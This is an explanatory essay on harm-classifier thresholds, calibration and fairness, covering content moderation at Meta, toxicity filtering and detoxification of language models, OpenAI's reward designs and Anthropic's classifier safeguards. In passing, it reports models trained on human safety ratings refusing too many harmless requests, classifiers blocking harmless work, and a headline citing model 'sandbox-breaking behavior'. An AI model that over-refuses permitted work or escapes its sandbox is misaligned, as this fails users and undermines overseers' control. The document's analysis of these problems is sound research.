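If the filter's percentages were accurate probabilities, the implied cost ratio (the threshold divided by one minus the threshold) changed as follows:

| Threshold | Where it applied | Implied cost ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Before the change | 4 | Wrongly hiding a comment is 4 times as bad as a miss |
| 40% | Israel, Lebanon and nearby countries | 0.67 | A miss is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment |
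| 25% | The Palestinian territories | 0.33 | A miss is 3 times as bad |

For Palestinians, the ratio fell to a twelfth of its earlier value. Suppose 100 comments each had a 30% chance of being hostile. The filter would hide all of them, including about 70 harmless ones, if they came from the Palestinian territories, but none if they came from Israel or Lebanon, which would leave about 30 hostile ones visible.

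A Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. This would be a good reason if the filter scored comments as though hostile ones were equally common everywhere. If the odds that a comment was hostile were twice as high in the territories, a score of 25% there would then mean the same as 40% elsewhere. But if the scores already reflected that difference, a higher base rate wouldn't justify a lower threshold. Leaving the same amount of abuse visible in every region would mean hiding more harmless comments where abuse was most common.

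Meta could also have argued that missing a hostile comment is worse during a war, when it might incite violence, and that hiding a comment does less damage than deleting it. Those are reasonable grounds for lowering the threshold across the region. To justify lowering it further for Palestinians, Meta would have to show that the harm of missing a hostile comment, relative to the harm of wrongly hiding a harmless one, was twice as high in their case as in the rest of the region.

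The scores may also have been inaccurate. BSR had found that in May 2021, during an earlier outbreak of fighting, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on the Palestinian dialect, and that Meta sent posts in that dialect to reviewers who didn't understand it. BSR didn't know how much content in each country broke the rules, so it couldn't say what the right removal rates were. In 2023, according to the *Journal*, Meta's tools still performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic and sometimes had too little Hebrew data to work well. If the filter scored harmless Palestinian comments too high, the 25% threshold hid even more of them than the example suggests.

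Some Muslim employees objected that Meta wasn't keeping its promise of equal treatment. Meta had insisted that month that it applied its policies equally around the world and wasn't deliberately suppressing anyone's voice, as Interaksyon reported. But Meta required much less evidence to enforce its rules against Palestinians, though the written rules may well have been the same everywhere. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and accused Meta of silencing support for Palestinians, though it acknowledged that the cases weren't necessarily representative. Meta also admitted hiding some comments with Palestinian flag emojis in contexts it considered offensive, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023).

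Meta lowered its thresholds for removing violent and graphic posts too. In one case, a classifier removed a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and an automated system rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board criticised the lack of human review. The lower thresholds were supposed to be temporary, but the Board noted in its full decision that Meta hadn't restored the earlier ones by 11 December. Meta withheld account strikes for some automatic removals, so each mistake did less harm to the user and a low threshold was easier to defend.

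In its final response to BSR's review, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had directed Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. But it declined to track which groups hateful posts target, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had found that Meta recorded only the tier of each hateful post. Without a record of the group targeted, Meta can't measure whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts are becoming more common.

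### Should thresholds be higher or lower?

Supporters of higher thresholds argue that automated systems will always flag some legitimate speech, often from the people the rules are meant to protect. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, welcomed Meta's 2025 changes because it considers human review essential for catching such mistakes. The digital rights group EFF was encouraged that Meta had recognised the problem, and pointed to reports that the company's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

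However, EFF later condemned Meta's looser rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta had raised its thresholds and narrowed its rules at the same time, and someone can reasonably support the first change and oppose the second, because a higher threshold reduces mistakes in applying a rule, while a narrower rule changes what people may say.

People who favour lower thresholds can reply that abuse also silences people. In its decision about the threatened journalist, the Oversight Board cites a survey of women journalists in which over 40% had experienced offline harm linked to online attacks. It also cites research in which 30% censored themselves and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. A platform that counts only removed posts as lost speech leaves out the articles and comments these women didn't write because of abuse.

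This is a strong argument for acting on weak evidence of a threat, but a much weaker one for acting on weak evidence of a mild insult. Platforms can also send possible threats to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, provided that the reviewers respond faster than they did for the journalist.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms' transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but European law doesn't set an acceptable rate. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by the official languages of member states. The breakdown could reveal a classifier that works in English but fails in German, but not the problems BSR found in Arabic and Hebrew, which aren't official languages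 of any member state. The largest platforms must also assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, considering their severity and probability.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to a severity scale, though only for content harmful to children. Services that children are likely to use must aim to prevent them from seeing "primary priority" content, which means pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A second level includes bullying, hateful abuse and serious violence, from which services must protect the age groups at risk. For illegal content, the Act sets a standard of evidence, "reasonable grounds to infer" that an offence has occurred, but doesn't translate it into a probability, so a platform that uses a classifier has to decide which score is high enough.

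California's SB 243, passed in 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report how many referrals they made each year and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The law doesn't define levels of risk or set a maximum error rate. An operator could therefore double its referral count by lowering its threshold for making referrals, even if no more of its users were in danger.

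## What happens when language models are filtered, trained and graded with these scores?

Filtering and training with harm scores make language models less abusive, but can also make them worse at handling harmless text in some dialects or about some groups. Grading the models with the classifier that produced the scores can hide this damage. It's much less clear whether the models also learn a distorted sense of how bad different harms are.

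### Dropping toxic text before training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Some developers score each document for toxicity beforehand and remove those that score above a threshold.

To measure the effects of such choices, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models on differently selected text. In one experiment, they used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of English web pages, at five thresholds. The table compares each resulting model with one trained on all of C4:

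| Pages removed | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −24% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52% |

A threshold of 0.7 seems a reasonable tradeoff, since it cuts toxic output by almost a quarter and lowers performance on the other tasks by one or two percent. A threshold of 0.3 removes 39% of the text, and few people would call that much of the web toxic. Yet Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 for filtering, depending on the user's goals.

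Most of the 5.2% loss in recognising toxic text came from hate speech designed to fool classifiers. On the hardest set of such examples, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen's statements about minorities it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Longpre and colleagues had trained every model on labelled examples of each task before testing it, but this didn't make up for the missing text. A company that wants to use its model as a moderator therefore has a reason not to filter heavily.

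Some of these losses may be due to having less text to learn from. But when the researchers instead removed the 8% of C4 that Perspective scored as least toxic, question answering improved by 1.7% and recognition of toxic text by 1.4%, although toxic output rose by 16%. So the choice of text seems to matter as well as the amount. In the Pile, another collection they studied, books had unusually high scores for both toxicity and writing quality, so a toxicity filter will tend to remove novels along with abuse. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

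Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, and Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation didn't mention this limit. A developer who filtered web pages by submitting them whole would have kept or dropped each one based only on its opening lines.

### What detoxification does to harmless text

Developers can also detoxify a model after pretraining, making it less likely to produce abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One continued the model's training on harmless comments only. Two steered its choice of words away from toxicity as it generated text, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labels from the Civil Comments archive.

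The researchers measured the side effects with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing each word from 20 equally likely ones. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The researchers also compared tweets in white-aligned English with African American English (AAE) versions of the same tweets. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions. With the other steering method at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That ratio is hard to interpret because the method's usual setting makes perplexity nearly infinite, but for every method measured this way, the gap widened as the researchers increased the method's strength.

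Crowd workers then judged the detoxified models' writing to be less toxic than GPT-2's. But its quality fell further when the prompt was in AAE, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, because raters disproportionately label comments as toxic when the comments are in AAE or mention a minority. That is probably a large part of the explanation. But the models learned from news comments and the tests used tweets, and AAE tweets may be less like news comments than other tweets are. Repeating the experiment with randomly shuffled labels would help separate the two causes.

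Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering pretraining data also makes models worse at understanding these communities. Xu and colleagues altered a model that had already learned from unfiltered text, and Longpre and colleagues didn't report results by dialect, so neither study tested this claim directly. The claim is still plausible, since a filter that over-flags a dialect leaves the model less of it to learn from.

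### Rewarding answers that follow the rules

After pretraining, developers usually improve a chatbot through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The program is often a reward model trained on people's preferences.

Raters' preferences can be a poor guide to safety when their instructions are vague. In an experiment at OpenAI, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which wouldn't help people elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) therefore breaks OpenAI's policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model grades the answer by estimating the probability that each statement is true.

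The policy also specifies the right kind of response to each category of request: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or a full answer. If the model should refuse, a brief refusal is "ideal", a refusal with a lecture is "less good", and an answer that complies is "unacceptable". The reward adds these judgements to an ordinary score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>*φ*<sub>N</sub>

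Each *φ* is the probability that a statement is true or that the answer belongs in one of the three classes, and each *w* is the weight given to that probability. OpenAI sets the weights using example answers whose correct ranking it already knows. Suppose bomb-making instructions get 3 points for helpfulness and a refusal gets 0. The refusal must then get over 3 points more from the rules than the instructions do, or training will favour the instructions.

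This method accounts for severity mainly in the policy, which determines what the model should refuse. The weights only have to rank answers to the same request correctly. Bomb instructions don't have to lose more points than a racist joke, because both are classed as "unacceptable".

The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combined safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human ratings made the overall result worse, apparently by teaching the model to refuse too many harmless requests. The choice of grader matters a great deal, since the largest one judged 94% of the statements correctly and the next largest only 75%.

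### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse unsafe requests, fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that training should focus on what the answer contains rather than what the user seems to intend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. The model can answer in full, give general information without usable details, or refuse and suggest something safer. It should still refuse anyone who clearly states that they want to hurt people.

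The reward is a product instead of a sum:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. The safety score is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline, less severe ones. These invented values show how the reward works:

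| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| A general overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Severity now affects the reward directly, but the safety score also determines how much helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm. In this example, the answer that slightly breaks the policy gets the highest reward. If the grader had given it 0.6 for safety instead of 0.7, its reward would have been 0.54, and the fully safe overview would have scored higher.

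The scale also has a minimum score of 0. A definite but fairly minor violation and an extremely dangerous answer can both receive it, so the model doesn't learn from the reward that one is worse than the other. Like several commercial severity scores, this one combines how bad a violation is with how certain the grader is that it occurred.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged both versions' answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal or harmful activities. They considered 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and the new version's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

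The researchers also had a language model grade the severity of unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combined the size of the possible harm with its likelihood. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, moderate or high harm made up 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the lower share doesn't just reflect more minor mistakes. Much of the improvement may have come from differences other than the new training, which made biology answers more helpful but no safer in the controlled comparison.

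Other developers have taken a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which models are trained to give explanations and safer alternatives, partly because models trained to refuse often learn only the surface form of a refusal.

### Grading models with a changing classifier

Researchers have also used harm scores to compare finished models. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, gives a model the start of a sentence and uses Perspective to score the continuation. HELM, a widely used set of tests from Stanford, includes a version of this test.

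Jigsaw's updates to Perspective changed the scores it gave the same text. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the 2020 dataset RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply a fall of 46%. Of the about 25,000 full sentences that originally scored above 0.75, only 5,228 still did. The newer scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw was trying to reduce false positives, but a result from 2020 was no longer comparable with one from 2023.

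Comparing a new method's scores with older published ones can make the new method look better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its "expected maximum toxicity" fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 but copied UDDIA's published result would have given the new method a large, undeserved advantage. This measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each opening, to represent the worst case, and averages those scores across openings. Its name is misleading because the continuation with the highest score isn't necessarily the most harmful one.

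On HELM, rescoring changed the share of toxic output for 13 of 37 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (1st is the least toxic), although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had scores so similar that their order meant little even before the update. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, and several of them came from Cohere, where the researchers worked.

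### When one classifier both filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues point out a more basic problem when the same classifier selects a model's training text and then grades its output. Any mistake in the classifier affects both steps, so the grade can't reveal it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts before and after its developer filters the training data with a classifier that over-flags AAE and misses polite hatred:

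| Kind of text | Flagged by the classifier? | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse full of swearing | Yes | 60 | 10 |
| Politely worded hatred | No | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless AAE | Yes | 30 | 5 |

The classifier's count of toxic texts falls by 83%, from 90 to 15, but the number of harmful texts falls by only 50%, from 100 to 50. The 83% figure counts the loss of harmless texts in African American English (AAE) as progress.

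The toxic output figures from Longpre and colleagues have this weakness because Perspective both filtered the text and scored the results, so the 52% reduction at the strictest threshold could be an overestimate. Even with circular grading, some of the improvement could still be real. Crowd workers in Xu and colleagues' study also found detoxified models less toxic, and OpenAI's outside reviewers judged safety without knowing the policy that its models had learned.

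### One model, two sets of safeguards

Companies can also leave a model unchanged and use classifiers to block certain requests and answers. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing useful work in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

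Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research. An older, less capable Claude model answers the blocked requests instead.

Anthropic has been unusually open about accepting false positives. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that when the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they would catch some harmless prompts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless, because misuse could be catastrophic.

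Setting the threshold by how bad each kind of error is can justify this. If helping one attacker is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly blocking one request, the best threshold is a 0.0001 probability of harm, so the system should block a request even if it has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model lowers the threshold further, because a wrongful block then harms the user less. A virology question is less likely to come from an attacker if Anthropic has verified the laboratory that sent it, so its probability of harm may fall below the threshold.

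But these safeguards can also lower a model's performance on harmless tasks. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites figures from Anthropic in which the previous version of Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The security classifiers had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In August, it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in tests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust. If that's right, and users were making similar requests, more than half of the blocks in Fable 5.1 were unnecessary. But outsiders don't know how many harmful requests each version missed,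 so they can't tell how much of the drop came from better classifiers and how much from accepting more risk.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the original safeguards by arguing that most people's realistic alternative was using the weaker model all the time, not getting Mythos. Being sent back to the weaker model 5% of the time is clearly better. This is a good argument for releasing Fable, but the 5% is an average. A programmer might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist might have found Fable 5 almost useless for work.

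### Do models learn the wrong moral magnitudes?

A model trained on these scores might treat a rude joke and a plan for a massacre as similarly bad, or an insult as worse than a veiled threat. One reason to expect some distortion is that a filter with a threshold of 0.7 drops a document scoring 0.71 just as it drops one scoring 0.99. Another is that neither of OpenAI's reward methods reliably gives the worst answer a lower reward than a minor but definite violation.

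But although a reward that treats two violations alike gives the model no reason to rank them, it doesn't erase what the model learned about them from history books, court reports and news. The filtered models in the study by Longpre and colleagues did become worse at recognising some hate speech. Of these results, that is the closest to a change in what a model has learned about harm, but recognising hate speech is different from judging how bad it is.

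Blocked requests are also poor evidence about a model's values. Someone who saw only what Fable 5.2 blocks might conclude that it ranks routine virology among the most harmful topics. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, so the difference between them comes from the safeguards, not from how the model ranks harms.

*CORDA* (2026) studies models' moral priorities more directly by giving them moral dilemmas with an explicit order of priority among harms. Every model sometimes wouldn't follow the order, in 14.0% to 27.4% of cases depending on the model, even when it could correctly state which harm should come first. The models also responded differently to several dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the person would be harmed. *CORDA* connects this to safety training that teaches models to avoid anything resembling harm.

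The results don't establish that explanation, though it may be right. Many people also think that pushing someone to their death is worse than diverting a train towards them, so a model could have learned this distinction from ordinary text, and the distinction isn't obviously a mistake. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, likewise finds that they tend to avoid harm, but their judgements are often inconsistent and don't always match the principles they state. If a model's answers change with the wording of the question, it may not have a stable ranking of harms to distort.

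Studies have also found problems when models rate severity. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), which is subtitled "We are Not There Yet", used language models to rank answers from three smaller models by harmfulness. In the suicide-risk study described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 put posts in roughly the same order as a psychiatrist but often chose the wrong level.

Models can also misjudge the size of differences that have nothing to do with morality. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared human and model ratings of mistakes in descriptions. People's average ratings for mistakes about colour and about age were 20 points apart, while GPT-4o's were 2 points apart. Toxicity filters probably didn't cause that mismatch, so an odd severity rating alone doesn't show that harm scores distorted a model's values.

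To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward penalises all violations equally or in proportion to their severity. They could then repeatedly ask both copies which of two harms is worse and compare their rankings with people's. OpenAI's controlled pair of models is close to what this test would require, but Yuan and colleagues measured how safely and helpfully the models answered requests, not how they ranked harms.

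## Can the scores be corrected so that one threshold is fair to everyone?

Correcting the scores can make a single threshold only partly fair. With enough labelled examples, an operator can make a score of 0.8 mean roughly the same probability of harm for every group or language it can identify. A single threshold then sets roughly the same standard of evidence for all of them. But if some groups attract more abuse than others, the classifier will usually still flag harmless comments about those groups more often. Correcting the scores also doesn't fix the raters' mistakes.

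### How to measure calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort labelled texts into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots the average score in each bin against the share of its texts that are harmful. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> ÷ *N*) × |share harmful in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|

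Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of texts in the bin and *N* is the total. Suppose a site labels 1,000 comments. In one bin, 900 comments have an average score of 0.05 and 4% are toxic. In the other, 100 comments have an average score of 0.80 and 50% are toxic. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.039. It is small even though scores are 30 percentage points too high in the second bin, which contains every comment the site would consider removing. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.30.

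A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 8% of comments are toxic, a program that scores every comment 0.08 has an ECE of zero but can't tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, because they were overconfident. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, even when this makes its probabilities less accurate on new examples.

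### Stretching and shifting the scores

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit (the unbounded number behind a score) by a constant *T*:

corrected score = sigmoid(logit ÷ *T*)

Developers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the labels on texts the classifier wasn't trained on. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A score of 0.5 stays the same, and so does the order of the texts when ranked by score.

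Correcting for the base rate requires adding a constant to every logit. If the scores are calibrated for an even split between toxic and non-toxic comments, but only 8% of a forum's comments are toxic, the constant is log(0.08 ÷ 0.92), or −2.44. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.08. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, however large *T* is. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can correct both problems.

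The base-rate correction requires both the base rate the scores assume and the actual rate on the site. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests a way to estimate the site's rate from unlabelled texts. In a simulation, the estimates became less accurate as the classifier's calibration worsened, but using them was still much better than making no correction.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

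Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 sets of labelled prompts and answers. They compared each model's accuracy with its confidence in its verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The smallest average gap between the two, measured by expected calibration error (ECE), was 14.4 percentage points for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 for answers, from MD-Judge. The models gave many of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

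The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. A developer who looked only at F1 wouldn't know that its confidence scores were so unreliable.

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the scores. Besides temperature scaling, they used contextual calibration, which gives the model a blank input and adjusts for any preference it shows for one verdict. Some models did have such a preference. One version of Aegis-Guard gave a blank prompt only a 29% probability of being safe. These are average ECEs before and after each repair:

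| Guard model | Text judged | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| MD-Judge | Answers | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Answers | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

Temperature scaling might have done better if the researchers had fitted it separately to each test set. They had to choose each model's temperature using one small set and apply it to all the others. But the sets' labels probably also reflect different ideas of what is unsafe, as Qwen3Guard's results in strict and loose mode suggested. If so, no single correction could calibrate a model for all of them.

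Another of their tests revealed a fault that adjusting the temperature can't fix. When the chatbot's answer was blank, Llama Guard 3 gave it a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt but only 16% after an unsafe one. A blank answer is harmless in both cases, so the model's score partly reflected the prompt.

Some newer guard models are much easier to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that gives its verdict without reasoning first. Rescaling its scores with a single temperature reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. For a guard that reasoned before answering, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no range in which to set a threshold. When the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless content to be flagged, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

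In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, about 8.8%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. These figures come from different test sets, so they don't show which of the newer models is best calibrated or how much guard models have improved since 2024.

*UniGuard* (2026) builds calibration into training by penalising unreliable confidence scores. Without the penalty, the model gave high confidence scores to so few texts in unfamiliar settings that it would have sent most texts for review. With the penalty, a threshold chosen during development still worked reasonably well in those settings.

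### Why good overall calibration can hide errors

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 100 comments about one group and 100 about another, and 95 of the first set are toxic but only 65 of the second. The score is too low for the first group and too high for the second, but the errors cancel. Overall, 160 of the 200 comments are toxic, or 80%, so the classifier looks calibrated.

A large majority can also hide errors in small groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 comments. The model's overall expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.013, mainly because 18,217 of the comments mentioned no identity group. Among comments that did mention a group, the ECE ranged from 0.039 for those mentioning women to 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people.

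Some of that difference is probably noise. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people, and Surana divided them among 15 bins. With so few comments in a bin, the share that are toxic will differ from the average score by chance, and because ECE counts every gap as positive, these differences don't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore have had an ECE well above zero for this group. The evidence is stronger for the 276 comments mentioning white people, which had an error rate 20 percentage points higher than comments mentioning no group.

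Rescaling the scores of all comments with a single temperature didn't help, because the scores needed no correction overall. Giving small groups more weight in training helped the model rank harmless comments about them below abuse of other people, but roughly tripled the calibration gap for comments mentioning white or black people. Another training method made the groups about equally well calibrated, but only by making the scores much worse for everyone else.

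### Calibrating for many groups at once

Calibrating each large group separately isn't enough either. In Civil Comments, raters called 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexuality toxic. A classifier that scored all of them 0.284 would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but it would give "I am a gay man" the same score as a slur.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to prevent this. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, so the collection might include comments about gay people, first-person comments, and first-person comments about gay people. The basic algorithm looks for a group whose comments at some score are toxic at a different rate than the score implies, corrects those scores, and repeats until no large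 gap remains. This needn't make the classifier less accurate overall, because each correction moves the scores closer to the observed frequencies.

In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) tested a multicalibration method on Civil Comments with eight identity groups. They trained a set of small decision trees to adjust each score using the original score and the groups the comment mentioned. The calibration error for the worst-off group, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.119 to 0.025. Two earlier multicalibration methods reduced it to between 0.037 and 0.091, depending on their settings.

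This is strong evidence that developers can correct differences between known groups after training. But the method requires information about which groups a comment mentions, and it protects only the groups on its list. It also uses labelled data that could have gone into training the classifier. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier tests in which ordinary calibration sometimes produced better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction.

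### Why equal precision means unequal error rates

Even perfectly calibrated scores can't make every kind of error equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason while studying software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. At any threshold, the error rates, precision and base rate have to satisfy this equation:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

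If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and recall, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives.

Borkan and colleagues give a base rate of 8.0% for all of Civil Comments and 28.4% for comments mentioning homosexuality. Suppose a system has 80% precision and 70% recall for both. Out of every 1,000 comments, with counts rounded:

| | All comments | Comments mentioning homosexuality |
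|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 284 |
| Toxic and flagged | 56 | 199 |
| Harmless but flagged | 14 | 50 |
| Harmless in total | 920 | 716 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 6.9% |

At 80% precision, the system wrongly flags one comment for every four it flags correctly. Comments mentioning homosexuality are more often abusive, so a larger share of them is flagged correctly, and therefore a larger share is flagged wrongly too. A smaller share of these comments is harmless, so each harmless one is more likely to be flagged than a harmless comment on another subject.

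The site can equalise the false positive rates, but then precision or recall has to differ. If it keeps precision at 80% and lowers the false positive rate for comments mentioning homosexuality to 1.5%, recall for those comments falls from 70% to 15%, and the system leaves up about 240 of the 284 toxic ones. If it instead keeps recall at 70% and lowers the false positive rate to 1.5%, precision rises to 95%, compared with 80% for all comments. That would be better for everyone, but changing the threshold can't achieve it. It requires a classifier that separates abuse from harmless comments much more accurately.

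Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, harmful cases have the same average score in every group, and harmless cases do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is approximately true. Otherwise, the conflict remains whether an algorithm or a human moderator assigns the scores.

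### Which errors should be equal?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, matching the forecasts, but on the dry days the predicted chance of rain was much higher in A than in B. The mayor of A might complain that this hurt tourism, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so unequal error rates aren't necessarily a sign of discrimination.

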